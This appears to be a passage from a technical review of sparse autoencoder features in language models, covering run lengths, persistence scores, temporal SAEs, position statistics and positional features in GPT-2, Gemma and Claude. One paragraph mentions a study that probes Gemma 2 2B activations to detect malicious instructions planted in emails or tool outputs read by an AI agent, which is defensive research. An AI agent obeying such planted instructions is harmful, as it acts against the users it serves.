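The broadest measurements are also in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, which covers five language models with public SAEs. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have JumpReLU SAEs, and Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B have TopK SAEs. The texts are 2,722 samples from each of two English corpora, WikiText and The Pile, cut to between 150 and 225 tokens depending on the model's tokenizer. For each of the 1,000 most active features in a layer, the study averages the lengths of all its runs, then takes the mean or median of those 1,000 averages.

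In all five models, runs get longer with depth, mostly over the first half of the network. The trend levels off or reverses slightly in the last quarter. At the first layer, almost every feature fires for one token at a time. In deeper layers, some features average tens of tokens per run, but fewer than 1% in any layer average more than 25.

Runs are typically short at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B on The Pile, the mean run length without bridging gaps rises from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8. The texts are too short to contain runs of several hundred tokens, so the study could not have found any.

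Deeper features' higher firing rates do not explain their longer runs, at least in Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers shuffled the token positions within each sequence of The Pile, the mean run stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every layer, so most of the growth with depth disappeared. The small growth that remained comes from features whose firings are concentrated in certain texts. When the researchers shuffled positions across the whole corpus, the mean matched $1/(1-r)$ and did not grow with depth at all.

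The study's larger aim was to explain why activation vectors in the same text resemble each other. It measures the resemblance by the autocorrelation,

$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi_T]$$

where $\phi_T$ is the activation vector at the last token, standardised to have mean zero and average squared length one, and $\phi_{T-\tau}$ is the vector $\tau$ tokens earlier. Summed over all lags, the autocorrelation also grows with depth. Its correlation with mean or median run length across layers ranges from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and corpus. This is weak evidence of a link, since any two quantities that grow with depth correlate across layers.

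An ablation experiment gives a more direct measure. The researchers took the 500 longest runs of the most persistent features in the deepest layer with an SAE. They removed the feature's decoder direction from the activations on every token of the run except the last, then measured how much the average dot product with the last token fell. For comparison, they removed a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist. The ranges below cover the two corpora:

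| Model | One persistent feature | With two more persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9% | 5.8–7.5% | 59–68% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2% | 4.6–6.2% | 53% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2–13.3% | 18.0–24.3% | 44–60% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4% | 4.4–5.6% | 64–68% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3% | 10.3–20.3% | 66–68% | 0.1–0.2% |

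One direction out of thousands thus accounts for 3 to 13% of the resemblance within a run. The contrast with the control is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. Removing a unit direction $d$ from an earlier vector $\phi_t$ changes its dot product with the last vector $\phi_e$ by $-(\phi_t \cdot d)(\phi_e \cdot d)$. A feature that is silent at the last token usually has a small $\phi_e \cdot d$, so removing it barely changes the dot product. The persistent features were also stronger. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, they accounted for a median of 1.2% of the activation's squared length, compared with 0.29% for the controls.

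The researchers also measured the effect on the token just after the run. In Gemma 2 2B, the reduction fell to about 0.5%. In Pythia, it was still above 8%, roughly two-thirds of the effect inside the run. Much of the signal there seems to remain after the feature stops firing.

### Measuring a signal between firings

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures this kind of persistence with a score that does not require the feature to keep firing. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the projection of the activation vector at token $t$ onto the decoder direction of feature $j$, and $f_j^{(t)}$ the feature's activation. The persistence at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

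$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}$$

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its average when the feature fires, and the numerator is how much of that rise remains $\tau$ tokens later. If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature fires and 2 after another 16 tokens, then $R_j(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$. Brief dips below a threshold hardly affect the score, and a feature whose runs all last one token can still score highly.

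The study computed the score at eight lags from 1 to 512 tokens, on documents from The Pile of at most 1,024 tokens. It kept a feature only if it fired at least 256 times, had at least 64 firings with enough text after them at every lag, and showed a clear rise when it fired. Without the last condition, the denominator could be close to zero. The SAEs were ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. (A Matryoshka SAE trains a small set of features to reconstruct the input by itself, inside a larger set.)

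As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents. In natural documents, the median score stayed clearly above zero at a lag of 512 tokens, but in the mixed text it fell to about zero much earlier. They fitted a power law, $R \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, with $\beta \approx 0.32$ for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for mixed text. Under these fits, the score at lag 512 would be 14% of its value at lag 1 in natural text and less than 1% in mixed text.

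This control mixes sentences, which preserves the word order inside each sentence but destroys the document's topic, while shuffling the tokens of one text does the reverse. A feature for legal language could therefore have a high $R$ at 512 tokens just because the document is still a contract, without carrying information forward from earlier text. Shuffling the sentences within each document would show how much of the long-range score depends on their order.

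Past activations also contain a little information that the SAE misses. On Pythia, adding a weighted copy of the previous token's feature activations to the reconstruction removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's error, and activations from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22%. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.40% at one token back and almost zero at 16. Activations from unrelated text did not help. These reductions are small, so an SAE would gain little in reconstruction by using earlier tokens.

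### SAEs with slow and fast features

Ordinary SAEs encode each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that training them this way amounts to assuming that features are independent across tokens and that the number of features needed per token has the same distribution throughout the text. Language model activations violate both assumptions. A context of 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance of the current activation, whereas 500 random directions would explain about 22% in a model with 2,304-dimensional activations, such as Gemma 2 2B. Three groups have built SAEs that account for structure across tokens, each with a different definition of a slow feature.

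Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that high-level content, such as the subject of a passage, stays nearly constant across nearby tokens, while grammar and word choice change quickly. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content before training starts. Those features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% fill in what is missing. A further loss term makes the high-level activations $z$ similar on adjacent tokens:

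$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $i$ runs over the $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens in a batch. A second term swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token is more similar to its own predecessor than to the predecessors in other pairs, so the SAE cannot achieve a low loss by making all tokens alike.

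On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the high-level features grouped tokens by subject and by question, and the low-level features grouped them by part of speech. Classifiers trained on the SAE's features identified the subject and the question considerably better than classifiers trained on features from ordinary SAEs, and identified parts of speech about as well. However, the loss rewards anything that adjacent tokens share and other pairs in the batch lack, which could be layout or language as well as meaning.

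Lubana and colleagues do not assign features in advance. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of the current activation. It treats the predicted part as slow and encodes only the remainder sparsely. They report that the slow part divides stories into events and correctly parses garden-path sentences, whose openings are easy to misread. Run lengths are of little use for describing the slow part because it is dense. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 2,700 of the full code's 16,384 entries were non-zero per token on Pythia, and about 3,700 on Gemma.

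Persistent SAEs instead learn a timescale for each feature. A feature has a token-wise activation $a_j^{(t)}$, as in an ordinary SAE, and a state that the decoder reads:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The state follows the current token when $\lambda_j$ is near zero and averages over many tokens when it is near one. Training sets $\lambda_j$ to improve reconstruction. Most values are small, with a median of about 0.13 for Pythia-160M. The medians tend to be larger in larger models, reaching 0.34 for Pythia-12B.

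Even a slow feature's state decays quickly unless the feature fires again. Without another firing, the state halves in $\ln 0.5/\ln\lambda_j$ tokens. Among the example features in the paper, the slowest for Gemma has $\lambda = 0.918$, so its state halves in about eight tokens. The slowest for Pythia has $\lambda = 0.703$, and its state halves in two.

This matters for the paper's case study, in which Gemma 2 2B reads transcripts of an AI agent that encounters malicious instructions in an email or tool output. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations at the end of the malicious text and tested it up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with fast features or ordinary SAEs, but slow features retained a clearer signal. At $\lambda = 0.918$, less than 2% of a state remains after 50 tokens. Unless a few features are far slower, most of the late signal must come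 from features that fire again.

The new architecture reconstructs activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its main gain is that $\lambda_j$ ranks the features from fastest to slowest without labels. On Gemma, a classifier using only the slowest 1% of features identified the subject of spliced MMLU questions with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% of the same SAE's features and 0.83 for all of them. Averaging an ordinary SAE's activations over time with $\lambda = 0.9$ ruined the reconstruction but raised the AUC to 0.91, so someone who only wants to follow the subject of a text may not need a new SAE.

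The same study found that the high-level and low-level groups of a Temporal SAE do not clearly differ in $R_j(\tau)$. The high-level features changed more abruptly than the low-level ones on Pythia and less abruptly on Gemma, by a measure that Bhalla and colleagues introduced. Proponents of a rival method retrained these SAEs, so the comparison needs independent replication.

A slow feature in this sense need not have long runs. The states of the slowest 1% of features are very smooth, partly because the formula averages them, but their token-wise activations change more abruptly than those of ordinary SAEs. Slower features fire relatively more on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. A feature that fires only on a passage's commas has runs of one token, but its state can still track the passage's subject.

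### What long runs represent

Long runs would be a sign of abstract content if abstract variables governed longer stretches of text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* tests this idea on artificial 32-token sentences generated along a binary tree. Each hidden variable one level above the tokens governs two tokens, and variables at higher levels govern 4, 8, 16 or all 32.

A small transformer trained on these sentences encoded the variables roughly level by level. In its third layer, the variable for the first four tokens accounted for 99% of the variance at position 4 and 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three positions. At position 8, the variable for the first eight tokens largely replaced it. In the fifth and last layer, most of the persistent codes were gone and the activations mainly encoded information about upcoming tokens. This could explain why run lengths stop growing in the last quarter of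 layers in real models, although the experiment used only one grammar and one training run.

In this artificial language, abstraction and span are the same thing by construction, but in real text a concrete feature can stay active over a long span and an abstract one can fire only briefly. A feature that marks text inside quotation marks would fire throughout a long quotation but represent only punctuation. A feature for French or program code could stay on for an entire document. A feature for a contradiction between two claims might fire only on the word that completes it.

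Dense directions are another source of long runs. A layer's 1,000 most active features probably include nearly all its dense ones. Some dense features, such as the context-binding features of Sun and colleagues, seem to follow the content of the text, but others do not. The shuffling control rules out density alone as the cause of the growth with depth, but it does not rule out a continuous signal that drifts slowly around its middle value, which would also produce long runs.

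Most of the direct evidence suggests that features that stay active for longer tend to track the topic of the text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* lists slow features that respond to subjects such as cosmology, muscle cars and population-based cancer research, and fast features that respond to strings such as "U.S. Pat. No." These are selected examples with clear explanations, so they may not be typical.

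In a more systematic test on Gemma, the researchers followed a text with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. They tracked each feature that had fired in the first text, along with the eight features that most often fire near it. Those eight were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar firing rates and timescales showed none. Subject information therefore seems to persist in groups of features that take turns firing, which cannot be seen from the run lengths of single features. The chunk-level persistence lift of Wang and colleagues suits such features better because it does not require unbroken firing.

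Neither test separates subject from format, since documents on the same subject often share a layout and a vocabulary. Rewriting the same facts as prose, a table and a dialogue would help separate them. A feature for the subject should stay active in all three versions, while a feature for tables should fire only in the table, even if its runs there are long.

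## Where in a sequence a feature fires: measuring position ranks

Run lengths do not depend on where in a text the runs fall. Feature C in the example record fires on the first two tokens of every sequence, and it would have the same firing rate, prevalence and run lengths if it fired on the last two instead. To compare places in texts of different lengths, we can scale each position by the length of its sequence. For a firing at position $t$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens, the firing-position rank is

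$$u = \frac{t-0.5}{T}$$

Each token takes up an equal slice of the interval from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the midpoint of its slice. The ten positions in the example have ranks from 0.05 to 0.95. Subtracting 0.5 from $t$ makes the average rank over all positions 0.5 for a text of any length. With $t/T$, the average would be 0.55 in a text of ten tokens and 0.505 in one of a hundred, so firings in short texts would seem to come later.

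"Firing-position rank" does not appear to be an established term, and the quantity has no other settled name. The word "rank" also has other meanings in work on SAEs:

- The ordinal number of a firing within its sequence. Feature A's firing at position 3 is its first, although its position rank is 0.25.
- The rank of tokens by activation strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks tokens by a feature's mean activation on them, then computes how much of the feature's total activation comes from the top 30.
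- The rank of features by firing rate, as in a rank-frequency plot. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which aims to make models less toxic, selects the ten features that fire on the most tokens in a string of profane and derogatory terms.

### The firing rate at each position

The position-conditional rate is the share of sequences in which a feature fires at position $t$, among those long enough to have a position $t$:

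$$r_i(t) = \frac{1}{S_t}\sum_{s:\,T_s \ge t} a_{i,s,t}$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of sequences with at least $t$ tokens. Feature B has a rate of 1 at positions 2 and 9 and 0 elsewhere. Feature A has a rate of 0.25 at each position from 3 to 10.

If all sequences have the same length, a plot of $r_i(t)$ and a histogram of the ranks have the same shape. With unequal lengths they can differ a lot. Suppose a corpus has 50 texts of 10 tokens and 50 texts of 100 tokens:

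| Where the feature fires | Position-conditional rate | Position ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth token of every text | 1 at position 5 | Half at 0.45, half at 0.045 |
| Last token of every text | 0.5 at position 10, 1 at position 100 | Half at 0.95, half at 0.995 |
| A random tenth of the tokens in long texts only | 0.05 up to position 10, 0.10 after it | Evenly spread |

A feature tied to the fifth token has two peaks on the scaled axis. The feature in the last row fires evenly throughout every text in which it occurs, but its position-conditional rate doubles after position 10 because the short texts, where it never fires, drop out of the average. A plain count of firings at each position can also be misleading. For a feature that fires at the same rate everywhere, the count would halve after position 10 because half the texts have ended.

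### Which axis to use

Absolute position is the right axis when a feature's firing depends on how many tokens came before, for example because they give the model more context. A logarithmic scale often makes sense, since going from one token of context to ten probably matters more than going from 1,001 to 1,010. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the logarithm of the position in its regressions.

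Measuring position by distance from the end suits features that fire on closing formulas. However, the activations at a token depend only on the text so far, so they cannot directly reflect how many tokens remain. A peak near the end must come from text that usually precedes an ending.

The scaled rank suits texts whose parts take up fairly constant proportions, such as scientific papers with an introduction and a conclusion. It means little when researchers cut documents into pieces of fixed length, like the 128-token contexts in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, because a piece can start or end mid-sentence. All three axes are also equivalent when the pieces have the same length.

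Sometimes it is better to count a token's position from a marker in the text. Sun and colleagues consider position within a sentence or paragraph as well as in the whole context. *Many Are My Names* measures features at boundary tokens in a chat transcript, such as the newline just before Gemma's reply. Each of these tokens occurs once per sample, so conversations of different lengths can be aligned on them.

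### Summary numbers for the example

If a feature's firings fall at random in sequences of ten tokens, their mean position is 5.5. The table compares the four features by this and by several other measures that the rest of this section explains:

| Feature | Mean position | Mean rank | First firing (expected) | Distance from uniform | Position entropy (bits) | Correlation with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
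| A | 6.5 | 0.60 | 3 (1.2) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.50 | 2 (3.7) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1 (3.7) | 0.8 | 1 | −0.70 |
| D | 5 | 0.45 | 5 (5.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.03 |

B's mean position equals the value expected by chance, but only because its firings at positions 2 and 9 average out. A mean near the middle is therefore not evidence that position is irrelevant.

The expected first firing depends on how often the feature fires. If $n$ firings fall at random in a sequence, they divide the $T-n$ silent tokens into $n+1$ gaps, including those before the first firing and after the last. The gaps all have the same expected length, $(T-n)/(n+1)$, and the first firing comes one token after the first gap, so its expected position is

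$$1+\frac{T-n}{n+1} = \frac{T+1}{n+1}$$

If a feature's firings fall at random positions in a text of 1,000 tokens, the first comes on average at position 500.5 for a feature that fires once, 91 for one that fires ten times and 9.9 for one that fires a hundred times. A frequent feature therefore tends to start earlier than a rare one even if neither feature's firing depends on position.

### Three ways to test for position

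The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from a uniform distribution is the largest difference, at any position $t$, between the share of firings up to $t$ and $t/T$. All of C's firings occur by position 2, compared with an expected 20%, so its distance is 0.8. Unlike the mean, this measure detects B's pattern: half of B's firings occur by position 2, so its distance is 0.3. But the distance tends to be large when there are few firings. D has a distance of 0.5, the lowest possible for a single firing in ten tokens, so this value alone does not show that D tends to fire at any particular position.

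Position entropy measures how many positions the firings are spread over. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's firings that fall at position $t$, it is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The maximum entropy over $T$ positions is $\log_2 T$, or 3.3 bits for ten positions. Entropy ignores the order of the positions, so B and C both have 1 bit. It also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of firings. A feature that fires 16 times has at most 4 bits, even in 128-token contexts where the maximum is 7, so low entropy may only mean that the feature is rare.

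*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* combines position entropy with the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires. It classifies one feature as positional because the feature fires on many different tokens (a token entropy of 6.32 bits) but has a position entropy below a threshold, whose value the paper does not give. The paper describes this feature as firing at the start of sentences, which is hard to reconcile with low position entropy because sentences start at many places in a 128-token context. In the printed examples, the firing token matches the opening of the text shown with it ("Deb" with "Debbie Gregory"), so the feature more likely fires on the first token of the context.

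Rank correlation tests whether one quantity consistently rises or falls as another increases. Spearman's coefficient compares the ranks of the two quantities instead of their values. It is 1 if one always rises with the other and −1 if it always falls. Sun and colleagues use it to look for dense features that track position. They correlate the activation vector's projection onto the feature's decoder direction with the distance from the start of the context, paragraph or sentence. They count a feature as tracking one of these distances if the correlation is above 0.4 or below −0.4. They found it hard to distinguish features that track periods from those that track newlines, which is partly to be expected because the start of a paragraph is also the start of a sentence.

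The same cut-off would not work on the zeros and ones of the firing record. If a feature fires on the first token of every 1,000-token text and nowhere else, position completely determines its firings, but the rank correlation is only −0.05 because nearly all the entries are tied at zero. Rank correlation also misses symmetrical patterns such as B's, for which it is zero.

### Moving whole runs

Each of these tests needs a null model. The simplest is to shuffle the tokens within each sequence, as for run lengths, but this treats firings as independent of each other. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar null model to test whether a feature's firings match those of any feature in another SAE. For each feature, it draws 20 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the set on which the feature fires.

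If firings come in runs, a null that scatters them at random makes position effects look more significant than they are. Feature A fires on eight of ten tokens, starting at position 3. If the eight firings were scattered at random, the probability that the first two tokens would be the silent ones is 1 in 45. But A's firings form a single run, which can start only at position 1, 2 or 3. If all three are equally likely, the probability of starting at position 3 is 1 in 3, so A provides no real evidence of a late start.

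The error can be just as large in a big sample. Suppose a feature has 400 firings in long texts, with a mean rank of 0.54. If the firings are independent, the standard error is about 0.014, so the mean is nearly three standard errors above 0.5. If they come in 20 runs of 20 tokens at independent places, the standard error is about 0.065, and chance could easily produce a mean of 0.54.

A better null keeps each run intact and moves it:

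1. For each sequence, note the lengths of the feature's $m$ runs and remove them, leaving $T-n$ silent tokens.
2. Choose $m$ different places at random from the $T-n+1$ available, which are the spaces between silent tokens and the two ends.
3. Insert the runs in random order, one in each place. At least one silent token then separates any two runs, so none can merge.
4. Compute the chosen statistic over all sequences.
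5. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one.

For feature C, each sequence has eight silent tokens and one run, which can go in nine places. The probability that all four runs start at position 1 is $(1/9)^4$, or about 0.00015. Shuffling the tokens individually would give $(1/45)^4$, which is 625 times smaller.

Even 0.00015 is correct only if the analyst chose to test position 1 before looking at the data. If any shared starting position would have counted, the first run could start anywhere and the other three would have to match it, which has a probability of $(1/9)^3$, or 0.0014. Testing every feature in an SAE also requires a correction for the number of features. Among 16,384 features that don't depend on position, two or three would be expected to reach 0.00015 by chance.

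The same method shows that B's pattern is unlikely to be accidental. Two separate one-token runs can be arranged in 36 ways, so the probability that all four sequences share an arrangement by chance is $(1/36)^3$, or about 0.00002.

By chance alone, long runs cover the middle of a text more often than its ends. Wherever A's run of eight starts, it covers positions 3 to 8, but it covers position 1 only a third of the time. A feature with long runs may therefore seem tied to the middle of a text just because its runs have to fit inside. Comparing its positions with those of the moved runs, rather than with a uniform distribution, accounts for this.

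Moving runs separately is not enough if the runs cluster, because it scatters them over the whole text. For example, a feature that fires on every comma in one paragraph has many one-token runs close together. Shifting the entire pattern by a random number of tokens instead, and wrapping whatever passes the end around to the beginning, preserves the spacing between firings except where the old end meets the old start.

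### Reading the shape of the distribution

A significant result shows that firings depend on position in the sample, but the cause can be either position itself or the kind of text that tends to appear there. The common shapes all have explanations of both kinds:

| Shape | Positional explanation | Contextual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Position has no effect, or only position within a sentence matters | The words that activate the feature are evenly spread |
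| Early peak | The first token has unusual activations, or there is little context so far | Titles, bylines, greetings, import statements |
| Late rise | The model has more context to draw on | Conclusions, reference lists, second mentions of a name |
| Two peaks | The feature responds near both ends of a fixed-length context, or at one fixed position in texts of two typical lengths (on the scaled axis) | The greeting and signature of a letter, or the openings of a prompt and a reply |
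| Periodic | The model's encoding of position has a repeating component | Table rows, list items, lines of similar length |

The contextual explanation is often the more likely one, because many features depend heavily on particular tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that 30 to 78% of the features it examined got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The position ranks of such a feature will largely follow those of its tokens. For example, a feature for "Dear" will have an early peak in a collection of letters even if it has no access to position.

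When a feature's firing peaks early in the sequence, position 1 is worth checking separately. Gao and colleagues found that activation vectors there are generally more than ten times as long as those elsewhere, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports some of its correlations separately for the first position and for all others. Masking the BOS token may not remove the problem if the model read the text without one, since the first word is then at position 1. If the peak disappears when position 1 is left out, the unusual first vector is a likely cause. That vector cannot fully explain a broader peak. For example, a GPT-2 feature in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* fires on 6 to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later.

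Many features may fire more often late in a sequence. Gao and colleagues found later tokens harder to reconstruct and suggested that their activation vectors contain more features. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. It then keeps rising more slowly for SAEs on the residual stream, but peaks at around the tenth token for SAEs on MLP layers. Both results are about reconstruction error, so they support the suggestion only indirectly. If L0 rises with position, a feature's rate should be divided by the average rate of all features at the same position. Under TopK, this average cannot rise because L0 is fixed.

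Some features also need a few words of context before they can fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and marked the token where the feature should fire. In about 30% of these texts, five or fewer tokens came before the marked one. Failures to fire were more common in these short-opening texts, although the feature still fired in most of them. The effect could be larger for features in general, because they kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their known examples after those examples were cut to ten tokens on either side. This excluded between half and four-fifths of the features in the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested.

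Periodic firing is easy to miss in pooled data. If a feature fires at the start of every line and line lengths vary between texts, the peaks from one text fill the gaps in another, and the overall distribution looks flat. Measuring position within the line would reveal the pattern. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, describes features that fire at particular places in a list whatever the items are. They do not fire on the first line, so the place within a line is not enough to activate them. The model probably needs an earlier line to match places against, which would make these features depend on context even though they appear to count positions.

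## Features tied to position, and features that only look as if they were

In natural text, it is hard to tell whether a feature responds to a position or to the words that usually appear there. This is much easier for one SAE trained on GPT-2 small, because anyone can list every vector it could receive.

### A case with a complete list of inputs

This SAE has 24,576 features and reads GPT-2's activations before the first layer. At that point, the vector at each token is the sum of a learned embedding $e_v$ for the token $v$ and a learned embedding $p_t$ for its position $t$. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so there are about 6.4 million possible vectors. The complete list of these vectors contains every token once at every position, so a feature for "Dear" can't fire most often at early positions just because letters tend to start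 with that word.

The pre-activation of a feature with encoder row $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ also splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot (e_v + p_t) + b_i = w_i \cdot e_v + w_i \cdot p_t + b_i$$

The first term barely varies across tokens for a purely positional feature, and the second barely varies across positions for a feature that responds only to tokens.

The positional score of a feature is its average activation over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, taken at the position where this average is highest:

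$$\max_t \frac{1}{V}\sum_v f_i(v,t)$$

The scores fall off quickly, and only about 50 features, or 0.2% of the total, stand out as positional. A feature that fired strongly on every token at every position would also score highly, so the scores need checking against a plot of average activation by position. In that plot, each positional feature appears as a bump covering a range of neighbouring positions. There are fewer positional features than positions because the vectors for adjacent positions are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate features.

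GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, but after position 128 this SAE's reconstructions become worse than random vectors of similar norm. Features for early positions fire again at late ones, and token features become unreliable. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep" late in the context. In a firing record from longer texts, this SAE would therefore show second peaks and late rises unrelated to how GPT-2 represents position. The length of the SAE's training texts is worth checking before interpreting such a pattern.

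### Models without position vectors

Most recent language models do not add a vector for each position. As *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) explains, rotary position embeddings instead rotate pairs of dimensions by an angle proportional to the position. The rotation applies to the query and key vectors, from which an attention layer computes how much one token attends to another. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the attention score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

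$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\,k$$

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the text. An SAE trained on the input to the first layer of such a model could not learn any positional features, because the vectors there contain no information about position. SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, also do not seem to break down beyond their training length as the GPT-2 SAE does.

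Position still appears in later layers, since the distance to the first token is a relative distance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes linear regressions that predict the logarithm of a token's position from a middle layer's activations, in texts of up to 128 tokens. The $R^2$ on new articles is 0.99 for GPT-2 and between 0.92 and 0.97 for seven models with rotary embeddings. Part of this fit may come from words that are typical of openings. Even so, rotary models can have features that track position, though these must get their information from attention.

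### Distance from the start, the last newline and the last period

Sun and colleagues used the rank correlations described in the previous section to find dense features that track position in Gemma 2 2B, which has rotary embeddings. They computed the correlations on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, and approximated the start of a paragraph by the most recent newline and the start of a sentence by the most recent period. They used projections instead of firings because they expected a feature's decoder direction to encode position even where the feature is below its firing threshold.

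Features that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10 of the model's 26, while features that track distance from the start of the context occur throughout. The distance-tracking features have such long runs, even relative to chance, that Sun and colleagues excluded them as outliers from a plot of run lengths. Long runs can therefore come from position alone, without a persistent topic.

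At their cut-off of 0.4, distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks, so a feature can qualify even if other things influence it much more.

Sun and colleagues inserted extra formatting newlines into a text to test whether the paragraph features simply respond to newline tokens. A layer 5 feature that activates at the beginnings of paragraphs was unaffected, so they conclude that it tracks real paragraph breaks. The test rules out a simple count of tokens since the last newline, but the feature could instead be responding to the kind of sentence that tends to open a paragraph. One of the sentence-tracking features in the same layer is especially active on topic sentences. Shuffling the sentences within each paragraph would help distinguish the two explanations. A position feature would still activate on whichever sentence came first, while a topic-sentence feature would activate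 on the topic sentence wherever it was moved.

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found two position features that recurred in SAEs trained in different ways and were always the two densest features. One activates more strongly the later a token is in the context and fires on about 40% of tokens. The other activates more strongly early in the context, except at the first position, and fires on about 35%. Gao and colleagues suspect that TopK suppresses the weaker activations of these features. If so, a gradual change in activation would look in the firing record as if the feature switched on or off partway through the text.

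### Counting characters in a line

A feature that is active only in the middle of some range has a rank correlation with position near zero, so the method of Sun and colleagues would miss it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a family of such features while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

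They used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads several layers at once, with 10 million features. For test data, they removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, so the same word appears at many different character positions in a line. They then averaged each feature's activation at each character position.

Ten features had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. At most counts, two neighbouring features are active. On the last word of one prompt, for example, one active feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider at higher counts. This pattern would not be obvious if position were measured in tokens from the start of a text, because the firings would look periodic or evenly spread. Before they made the synthetic text, Gurnee and colleagues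 saw dozens of features that were vaguely about newlines and could not tell them apart by reading examples.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count of characters in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve along which the count increases, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features are directions near points on this curve. Mixing two or three neighbouring features reproduces the stretch between them, with slight kinks.

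Interventions suggest that the model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it strongly affects the predictions only when the next token is a newline. In one prompt, replacing the vector's component in the six dimensions with the average for a different count also changed whether the model broke the line.

Apart from the reconstruction error, the ten features and the curve contain the same information. Gurnee and colleagues argue that ending the analysis at the features imposes a "complexity tax", because it describes a simple object as many separate pieces.

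### Why the number of positional features means little

If position lies on a curve, the number of features that cover it depends partly on the SAE. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more features that each fire less often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also finds that SAE features cover curved structures as overlapping local detectors, and concludes that the detectors have geometric meaning only as a group.

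The linebreak study is more reassuring on this point, because crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. But some features split, and in one crosscoder three features cover roughly the range from 20 to 45 characters. One is active in lines of any width, another is more active in long lines, and the third is more active close to the line's limit. A count of positional features could include one or all three of them.

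Suppose $m$ features in an SAE cover a range of positions evenly, with two active at each position. Each feature then has a firing rate of $2/m$, and the rates sum to 2 for any $m$. If one SAE has ten such features and another has 50, the rates are 20% and 4%, so all the features in the first are dense and none in the second are. A search restricted to dense features would find ten positional features in the first SAE and none in the second, although both represent the same positions.

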